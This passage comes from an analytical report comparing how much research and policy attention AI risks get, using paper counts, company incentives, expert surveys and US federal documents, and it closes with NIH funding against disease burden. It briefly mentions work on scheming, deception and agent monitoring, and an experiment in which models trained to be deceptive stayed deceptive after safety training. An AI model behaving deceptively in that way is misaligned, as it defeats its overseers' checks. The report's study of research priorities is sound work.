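People comparing topics within the field can also mistake a fall in a topic's share of papers for a fall in the number of papers. According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and intelligence rigorously, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Much of this last group is training models to behave as intended or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

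Multiplying these shares by the number of safety papers in each year gives approximate counts:

| Group | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Everything else | 9% | 3 | 7% | 90 |
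| All safety papers | 100% | 34 | 100% | 1,282 |

Interpretability's share of papers fell by over 20 percentage points, but the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold. Researchers published slightly more papers on agent foundations in 2025 than in 2020, although Silva and Oduro write that the topic almost disappeared. There were 37 papers on it over the six years, or about six a year, so it stayed small and about the same size.

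The shares for 2020 are also unreliable, because there were only 34 papers that year. If conferences had rejected two of the six papers on agent foundations, its share would have been 12.5% instead of 17.6%. Silva and Oduro mark every year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

Each topic's share of papers shows what new researchers have chosen to study, and hardly any chose agent foundations. Measuring how much work exists on a topic requires the count, because a danger's share can fall when people publish more about something else, even if the danger is as well studied as before.

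### Topics that go by other names

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the main topics of safety papers were discrimination and "information hazards", a term they use for misinformation and factual errors. In biosecurity, the same term usually means true information that could help someone do harm, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous. Weapons come under "malicious uses", which had substantially fewer papers, so a biosecurity donor could easily mistake the finding for good news about work on weapons.

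Cognitive and mental health had the fewest papers, 10 of about 18,000 on all subjects in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers at these conferences on deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI, and only two on addiction. But they cite several studies of deskilling published elsewhere. One, in a medical journal, found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after regularly using an AI assistant. Another surveyed more than 300 office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Deskilling may still be neglected, but the lack of papers at computer science conferences doesn't show that nobody studies it.

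Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. They acknowledge that this is partly because the definitions class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also looked at the wording of all 254 papers in which race was an important topic, whichever class they were in. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others studied safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats harm to Black people as "bias" when it should treat it as a safety problem. Either way, anyone who counted only safety papers would miss nearly all the research on this harm.

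### Research on AI in everyday use

Researchers can publish many papers on a topic while doing little research on how released products affect people. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them, or 12%, as research on safety and reliability.

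Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies produced 1,527. Safety papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for terms connected with risks after release, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched. None of the 22 papers on effects such as flattery and persuasion covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

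The search's medical terms include "hospital" and "clinician", so it might miss a paper on diagnosis that uses neither word. Many of its matches also had little to do with safety. The language model classed only about eight of the 45 finance papers (18%) as safety research.

Misinformation and accuracy account for 113 papers, about 2% of the total. Strauss and colleagues see a serious gap, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the same subjects dominate safety research. Both can be right, because misinformation may get more papers than other safety topics and still be a small part of all research on generative AI. Neither comparison shows whether there is enough research for the size of the problem.

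More money would not necessarily fill the gap, because even a researcher with a large grant may not be able to do the most useful studies without companies' records. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their products, and that outside researchers rarely get to see them. They found only four papers on how companies moderate and filter what their systems produce, although both are common safeguards. Silva and Oduro's figures fit this explanation. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, and fewer than 1% use evidence from systems already in public use.

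### Why companies publish on some topics and not others

Companies have more reason to study some dangers than others. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on the safe development of AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The first version reported 61 papers, but errors in the code had excluded some relevant ones, and the corrected version has 80.

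Delaney and colleagues sorted the papers by topic and asked how each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products:

| Topic | Papers | Incentives for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help in designing models |
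| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows products to serve higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it might make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable, but some methods are far from ready |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | May also help companies comply with privacy law |
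| Model organisms | 1 | Might cause public alarm or legal liability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |

(Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait in order to study it. The study also found no papers on control.)

The largest topic is also the one that most improves products. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much better at doing what its users ask. A company's values can also influence which topics it studies. Anthropic produced roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its history more than commercial incentives.

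They expected companies to remain reluctant to work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which looks for ways to make AI safer from the start. Later conference papers are consistent with this for the first two topics. Among papers from 2020 to 2025, Silva and Oduro found only 3 on model organisms and 19 on interactions between AI systems, including papers from outside companies.

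Researchers may still be working on a topic for which the search found no papers. Google DeepMind has a team that studies games and interactions between agents, and it published a set of tests for cooperation that the search missed for reasons such as titles without the right keywords. Safety by design also has support from outside the companies, including £59 million from a British government agency for one approach. But some low counts reflect a considered judgement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from it because it had become pessimistic about getting results in time.

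Companies also keep some research secret. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, because a paper on defences can help attackers get round them. Competition is another reason for secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held back papers to protect its products. If so, a company could do more safety research in a year when it published less.

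Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why even university researchers neglect deskilling and addiction. A program can often detect toxicity in a single sentence, but detecting dependence would require following a user across many conversations. Academics need results they can publish quickly, and many study problems that industry has already chosen. Companies, meanwhile, lose business if their products encourage people to log off. Chalkidis and Søgaard base these explanations largely on their own impressions, and universities don't always follow industry. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

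A funder can still learn something from company incentives. If companies avoid a topic because it might expose them to lawsuits, their silence is very weak evidence that the topic is unimportant. If they publish many papers on a topic because the research improves their products, they will probably continue without a grant.

### What specialists rank highest

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. It divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. The survey encouraged respondents to skip areas they didn't know well.

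For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

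Multiplying the average importance by the average tractability gives an area's "promise", with a maximum of 25. The table sets the five highest scores beside the closest topics in Silva and Oduro's count:

| Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Closest topics among conference papers | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | No close match | |
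| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | Dangerous-capability tests, biorisk | 12 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | Monitoring, control | 20 |
| Tests of ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | Dangerous-capability tests | 11 |

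The table contains 46 different papers, about 2% of the 2,182, counting only once the 11 papers on dangerous-capability tests that appear in two rows. Papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72%.

Silva and Oduro don't give yearly figures for these small topics, but we can put an upper limit on their share of the recent growth. Even if all 46 papers had appeared in 2025, they would have been less than 4% of that year's safety papers. Another 113 papers deal with scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge. Some of these may be relevant to monitoring agents. If we count them all and assume they also appeared in 2025, the limit rises to 12%. On this classification, most of the growth was in other topics. Few authors could have responded to the survey in 2025, since it came out only in May of that year.

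Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked consistently high in the survey. It accounts for less than 1% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted and none of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues found. Only 20 to 25 people worked on it in 2025, by the estimate in the previous section. Each count could miss relevant work under other names, but together they are fairly good evidence that the topic is neglected.

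#### Why the categories don't match

The count of 46 papers is probably too low, because Silva and Oduro give each paper one main topic. A paper on looking inside a model for signs that it is lying may count as interpretability, even though it could help against scheming. The study also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests for dangerous abilities are often benchmarks, so the study could be missing many relevant papers.

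A count of safety papers can entirely miss research on how abilities emerge, the survey's top area. Learning in advance when models will be able to do something dangerous would be very useful for safety, but a paper that simply measures how models improve with size would probably count as general machine learning.

The studies also divide the field in different ways. Chalkidis and Søgaard sort papers by harm, Delaney and colleagues sort them by research approach, and Strauss and colleagues focus mainly on whether a paper deals with AI before or after its release. A paper on stopping a medical chatbot from inventing facts could count as an information hazard, as honesty research or as a medical use. Adding up the studies' totals would therefore count some papers several times.

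The ranking is uncertain. Only three people rated the importance of tests of whether AI helps with weapons. If one of them had rated it one point lower, the area's promise score would have fallen from 20.22 to 18.78, moving it from second place to below the other four areas in the table. O'Brien and colleagues say the results should be read only as a guide to direction.

Dividing promise by the number of papers also would not give a valid share ratio. In the three-factor formula, tractability is the effect of a percentage increase in resources, but the survey asks about a fixed $10 million, which is a larger percentage increase for a small area than for a crowded one. Respondents may therefore have already taken crowding into account, in which case dividing by the number of papers would count it twice. The scale also understates large differences, because even a problem a hundred times as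 important as another can be rated at most five times as high.

#### Important, but not for $10 million

Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some of these are security engineering, such as controlling access to models, protecting the hardware and software supply chain, and keeping data secure while computers process it. Others aim at a deep understanding of models, for example by studying their internal reasoning or drawing out the knowledge they contain. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

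These areas may suit a large grant better than a small one, like the dams that needed an $8 million survey, so a low tractability score is no reason for a government not to fund them.

Paper counts are a poor guide to how well data-centre security and interpretability are covered. Engineers can secure a data centre without publishing anything, and may have good reason to keep the details secret. Interpretability has 761 conference papers, more than any other safety topic, but if the respondents are right about the scale of work it needs, hundreds of small projects may still leave the hardest questions unanswered.

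### Papers and progress

A paper adds one to the count whether it solves a problem or shows that nobody has solved it. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to be deceptive, then applied standard safety techniques. The models generally remained deceptive. This important result gave people more reason to worry about deception. Many of the 422 papers on red-teaming also report new ways to attack models, which reduces risk only if somebody uses the findings to build better defences.

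The number of papers doesn't show how much effort went into a topic either. Silva and Oduro found only 16 papers on scheming, deception and control in six years, but an estimated 55 to 260 people worked on scheming in 2025. Some of those people may publish elsewhere, work on long projects or build tools for use inside a company.

Papers also differ widely in influence. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Carnegie Mellon University has 878 papers on generative AI with about 17,000 citations, while OpenAI has only 64 papers with about 17,700 citations. The data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's citations by almost three quarters but its number of papers by less than 2%.

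Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, but they don't measure how much safer it makes anyone. The quality of safety tests, for instance, matters more than their number. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to design tests that their own models will pass. Ten papers on lenient tests could do less to protect the public than one independent test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model.

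## US federal AI documents compared with expert ratings of risk

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 684 US federal documents on AI mention each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy, and compared the counts with ratings by 272 experts. Almost half of the documents mention the security of AI systems, but only 21 mention the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, which the experts placed among the five most severe risks.

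### Breadth and depth

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They include bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

A language model scored each document from 1 to 3 for every risk. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly without specific measures, and 3 ("good coverage") if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to discuss the risk itself, so a description of an oversight board counts towards "governance failure" only if it explains how oversight might fail. The scores for sectors work in much the same way.

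*Breadth* is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk or sector. *Depth* is the share of those documents that reach good coverage of it. For AI system security, breadth is 49% (332/684) and depth is 22% (73/332).

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
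| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | |

("Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. "Multi-agent risks" come from the way AI systems interact.)

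System security gets twice as many mentions as transparency, but almost the same number of documents treat each of them in detail. Toxic content and environmental harm get 38 mentions each, but 17 documents have good coverage of toxic content and only two of environmental harm. Competitive dynamics ranks fourth by mentions and ninth by good coverage. Many documents refer to a race with other countries or between companies, but few recommend ways to address its dangers.

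No risk has a depth above 50%. Hung and colleagues suggest that brief coverage may sometimes be deliberate, because it leaves regulators room to adapt. They also find that officials write most about risks that fit established kinds of regulation, such as privacy and security. Multi-agent risks are new and highly technical, and people disagree about what counts as a fair distribution of AI's benefits.

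The documents cover sectors just as unevenly. National security appears in 415 of them and the rest of public administration in 392, both with a depth of nearly 70%. Health care appears in 170 and finance in 93, with depths of just under 40%. Some of this difference is expected, because federal documents are often instructions to federal agencies.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

The ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

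Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The number qualified to rate a risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 80 for power centralization. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

1. negligible
2. minor
3. substantial, such as 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million
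4. severe, such as up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion
5. catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion

The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democracy. An expert who assigns 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% and 20% to the five severity levels for a risk gives it a mean severity of 3.4.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have had very different policies in mind.

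These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, with the document counts added:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
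| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 91 | 25 |

(The appendix to Hung and colleagues' study prints the definitions of fraud and weapons under each other's names. If the counts are also swapped, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, 62 of them with good coverage.)

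The order of the five means very little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05, and the 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe from power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, includes the estimates for the other four. But such small differences can't explain the gaps in attention. The experts rated power centralization and competitive dynamics about equally severe, yet twelve times as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention power centralization, and 41 times as many cover it in detail.

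A risk's weight also depends on how easily it can be reduced, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. In their two scenarios, pragmatic mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and 7 for power centralization. This could mean that competitive dynamics is easier to reduce, but the study's design can't separate that explanation from others. Even if it is easier, a ratio of 10 to 7 only weakly justifies a ratio of 12 to 1 in documents.

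#### Beliefs, not measured frequencies

Saeri and colleagues warn that the probabilities summarize what the panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts specialize in AI risks, and most have no record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

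The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reject combining these estimates into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Treating them as independent events with a 10% chance each would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Some of the catastrophes also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

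The "catastrophic" level also covers very different outcomes. Experts would use it for a $100 billion loss, a million deaths, or a permanent authoritarian government. The five-year chance of a pandemic-sized death toll from AI could therefore be much lower than the figures in the table.

The comparison between risks is somewhat more reliable than the individual percentages, because the order would stay the same if every expert exaggerated every danger by the same factor. Experts from all fields could also name their three greatest concerns, which helps check whether only specialists worry about power centralization. It came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

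### The divergence score for finance

To compare sectors, Hung and colleagues used another part of the Delphi study, in which experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. A rating of 1 means "not at all vulnerable" and 5 means "extremely vulnerable". Finance received a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud. (A bank, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, paid for the Delphi study. It reviewed the design but, according to the study, did not influence the results.)

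The simpler of the two scores in Hung and colleagues' study compares vulnerability with breadth:

- normalized vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4
- sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk
- attention divergence = normalized vulnerability − sector share

For finance and fraud, the normalized vulnerability is (5 − 1) ÷ 4, or 1. Finance appears in 20% of the documents that mention fraud, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

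The score would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance. But the category also includes plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual images, and a bill on fake nude photographs has no reason to discuss banks. The score therefore doesn't show that 80% of the protection is missing. Finance appears in 20% of the documents on fraud and 14% of all 684, so officials writing about fraud are more likely than usual to mention it.

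Most other scores are positive for the same reason. A sector with a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, has a normalized vulnerability of 0.5, so half of the documents on a risk would have to mention it for the divergence to be zero. Experts can rate all 14 sectors as highly vulnerable, but few documents discuss all 14. Even national security, which more documents mention than any other sector, appears in only 44% of those on false information. Its divergence would be 0.31 with a rating of 4 and 0.56 with a rating of 5. Hung and colleagues therefore say that the scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of any gap.

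The scores also don't depend on how much the government writes, so every divergence would stay the same if it published twice as many documents with the same mix of subjects. But suppose Congress considered 100 new bills on sexual images and none mentioned finance. By the study's count, the share of documents on fraud that mention finance would fall from about 32 in 160 to 32 in 260. The divergence would rise from 0.80 to 0.88, although banks and their customers would be as well protected as before.

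#### Combining 24 scores into one

For each sector, Hung and colleagues square the 24 divergences, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large divergences more weight. For example, divergences of 0.8 and 0.2 would have an ordinary average of 0.5, but this method gives 0.58.

Squaring the divergences also removes their minus signs, so a high combined score could come from too much attention to a sector as well as too little. For example, if experts give a sector a rating of 3 for some risk, the divergence is 0.3 when 20% of the documents on that risk mention the sector and −0.3 when 80% do. Both add the same amount to the combined score. This ambiguity is unlikely to affect finance, which appears in less than 30% of the documents on every broad group of risks.

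A second score, the integrated governance divergence, also accounts for depth. It replaces the sector share with the square root of (sector share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 prevents a sector from scoring zero when every mention of it is brief. Suppose that 39% of the documents on both fraud and finance had good coverage, the same percentage as for finance in general. Adjusted depth would be 0.45, the square root of 0.20 × 0.45 is 0.30, and the divergence would fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

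Adding depth can raise the coverage figure for a rarely mentioned sector, even when fewer than half of its mentions are detailed, and lower it for a frequently mentioned one. For example, if 60% of documents mention a sector and its depth is 40%, its coverage figure drops from 0.60 to 0.53. Information and national security have a wider gap between vulnerability and coverage on the second score than on the first, and the formula may be part of the reason.

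Finance and health care still have the highest scores when depth is included. No document mentions AI welfare, so it adds its full vulnerability rating to every sector's score. When Hung and colleagues repeated the calculations without it, only a few sectors adjacent in the ranking swapped places, and finance still had the largest divergence on breadth. The ranking therefore depends little on how the scores are calculated, but it could still be misleading if the wrong documents were counted.

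### Laws that don't mention AI

AGORA usually leaves out general laws, even when they apply to AI. This matters most for finance and health care, the two sectors at the top of the ranking, because both have many rules. For example, a scam is illegal whether the caller imitates a customer's voice or uses AI to clone it, and a hospital has to protect patients' records whether an employee or a chatbot handles them.

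Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that general rules may not fully deal with some new problems, such as lending decisions that nobody can explain or algorithms that manipulate a market. That is plausible, but checking it would require reading the financial rules to see which cases they miss. The study also excludes state and local laws and private standards, and AGORA may lack secret national security documents.

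A rule can protect a sector without naming it. The Delphi panel gave most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, but judged users and the public most vulnerable. For example, a law requiring developers to prevent their models from cloning voices without consent would protect bank customers, but it would not be counted under finance unless it mentioned finance.

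General laws may also reduce power centralization. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections as remedies for risks of this kind, and the United States has laws on both that don't mention AI. But competition law is designed for companies that dominate a market, and it would be much less useful against officials who used AI to escape the normal limits on their power.

### What counts as a document

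The 684 documents include proposals as well as laws in force. A bill that never gets a vote can score 3 for a risk, even though nobody has to obey it. Some enacted documents took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the scores, has an online chart that can show enacted documents separately, but the comparison with the expert ratings combines them with proposals.

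The document that took 664 days is a section of a flood-forecasting law. It deals with a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research topic. It counts as much toward the total as a major executive order. The total also depends partly on how the archive divides long texts, since a single section of a law can count as a document.

### Errors in the scores

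CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. Six documents are enough to reject a bad model, but far too few to measure how often the selected model makes mistakes on 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way.

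The model has a known bias toward marking a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. Nearly every document in the archive uses such language, so the 267 mentions of governance failure are especially doubtful.

Random errors matter most for risks that few documents mention. If the model wrongly found a risk in 1% of the 684 documents, it would add about seven false mentions. That would hardly change the 332 for system security, but it could account for most of the nine for multi-agent risks. If the model missed as many documents on power centralization as it found, the true count would be 42, still a sixth of the count for competitive dynamics.

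The counts also can't simply be added up, because the categories overlap. Between 123 and 235 documents mention either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks, depending on how many mention both. (If the weapons and fraud counts are swapped, the range is 160 to 283.) The power centralization category combines two different risks, a seizure of power and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Its 21 documents could all be about who profits from AI, in which case none would deal with the danger that a small group might take control of a country.

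### Little attention, unknown protection

There is strong evidence that power centralization gets little attention. Few federal AI documents mention it, almost none propose detailed measures, and plausible coding errors would not change that. It also has few dedicated researchers, if lock-in is a fair comparison. The count of nine for multi-agent risks is less reliable on its own, but it agrees with the small numbers of papers and researchers. Specialists nevertheless ranked the topic high in the survey of research priorities.

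The zero for AI welfare means that federal officials wrote nothing about it in these documents, but the expert ratings can't show whether they should have. The Delphi study's severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and experts disagreed about what they were rating. Saeri and colleagues caution that the low ratings don't mean the panel considered the subject unimportant.

AI-specific documents rarely mention finance, but rules outside the archive may already protect its customers well. A regulator could respond to this finding by checking whether those rules still work when criminals and banks use AI. Without that check, the finding would be a poor reason to write a new AI law for finance.

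High counts need the same caution. Hung and colleagues describe documents that require an agency to prepare a plan for managing weaknesses in AI systems but give no standard for judging the plan. Each of these documents adds to the 332 mentions of system security, even though an agency could comply fully without fixing any weaknesses.

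## Medical research money and the burden of disease

Most diseases cause harm every year, so epidemiologists can estimate that harm from records of illness and death, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened. We can compare a disease's share of research money with its share of the harm. This comparison gives only part of the share ratio, because a disease's weight also depends on how much good further research would do.

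### Counting harm in healthy years

Researchers usually measure the harm a disease does in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, explains that a disease's DALYs are the years of life lost to early death, measured against a reference life expectancy, plus the years people live with a disability. A year with a disability counts as a fraction of a lost year, and the fraction is larger for worse conditions. A death 30 years early adds 30 DALYs, and 30 years lived with a condition weighted at 0.2 add six.

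The way a disease's burden is measured can reverse a comparison of research funding. In 2004, ischaemic heart disease, which narrows the arteries of the heart, killed about 531,000 people in North America. Depression killed about 1,000, because the statistics count suicide separately. In 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, spent $398 million on this heart disease and $335 million on depression, or about $750 per death from heart disease and $335,000 per death from depression. But depression also accounted for 4.6 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Per DALY, the NIH spent $73 on depression and $131 on heart disease.

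### How closely NIH money follows burden

In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of their burden. They found no relation between funding and the number of people who had a disease or developed it each year, and only a weak one with deaths. Disability-adjusted life years predicted funding best but explained only 39% of the variation. According to Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (1999), Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, found the correlation reassuring but acknowledged that funding differed as much as tenfold between diseases with similar burdens.

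Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis with NIH's 2006 spending. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding, years of life lost 12% and deaths 8%. The income of charities devoted to a disease explained 24% and, together with DALYs, 41%. Gillum and colleagues suggest that charities may lobby for funding or help researchers apply for it.

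These are ten of the 29 conditions. The dollars per DALY are calculated from the study's figures:

| Condition | NIH money, 2006 | DALYs, 2004 | Dollars per DALY | Above or below expected funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | $150m | 10,000 | $15,000 | +$89m |
| AIDS | $2,902m | 583,000 | $4,980 | +$2,474m |
| Breast cancer | $718m | 684,000 | $1,050 | +$258m |
| Diabetes | $1,038m | 1,473,000 | $705 | +$390m |
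| Dementia | $643m | 1,359,000 | $473 | +$18m |
| Lung cancer | $266m | 1,384,000 | $192 | −$364m |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398m | 3,048,000 | $131 | −$490m |
| Injuries | $355m | 4,484,000 | $79 | −$691m |
| Depression | $335m | 4,564,000 | $73 | −$719m |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | $67m | 1,647,000 | $41 | −$613m |
| All 29 conditions | $11,896m | 27,429,000 | $434 | |

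COPD, a lung disease, did slightly more harm than diabetes but received about a fifteenth as much research money. Assuming that more research would be equally useful for every condition, the share ratio is about 11 for COPD, about 6 for depression and 0.09 for AIDS.

"Expected" funding in the last column is what NIH typically gives a disease with that burden, not a proportional share. A disease with twice the burden gets on average only 37% more money, so one with ten times the burden gets less than three times as much. Expected funding per DALY is therefore higher for diseases with a smaller burden. Cervical cancer, for example, got $776 per DALY, well above the average, but this was still $113 million less than expected in total. For depression, expected funding was about $1.05 billion, whereas a proportional share would have been almost $2 billion.

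#### The latest figures

In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021), Ballreich, Gross and colleagues found that DALYs explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding across 46 diseases. In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (2024), Carter and Gevorkian compared five measures of burden with funding for 26 conditions, and none explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019.

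The two studies differ partly because Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which compare percentage differences and limit the influence of a few very large budgets. Carter and Gevorkian compared plain shares of money and burden. They also left out HIV, which received so much money for so little US burden that including it removed almost all of the correlation. Comparing plain shares is closer to what a taxpayer means by asking whether the money goes where the harm is, but a few unusual diseases can greatly change the result.

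Funding is also uneven within narrower fields. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* looked only at skin diseases and found a correlation of 0.32 between burden and funding, so burden explained about 10% of the variation in funding. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, got almost four times its proportional share, and itching, which is rarely fatal, got more than four times its share.

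#### Past budgets as a guide to later ones

Earlier funding predicts later funding much better than burden does. Ballreich and colleagues found that diseases' 2008 funding explained 88% of the variation in their 2019 funding. Once they accounted for 2008 funding, burden added no statistically significant information. The result was similar when they used 1996 funding instead, for the original 29 conditions.

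Stable funding was a problem because the burden of disease changed. Between 2008 and 2019, drug use disorders rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of the US burden, while HIV's share fell by 40%. NIH funding for drug use disorders rose by 25% after inflation, and funding for HIV fell by 19%. Both funding changes were in the right direction, but across all 46 diseases the correlation between changes in burden and changes in funding was only 0.08.

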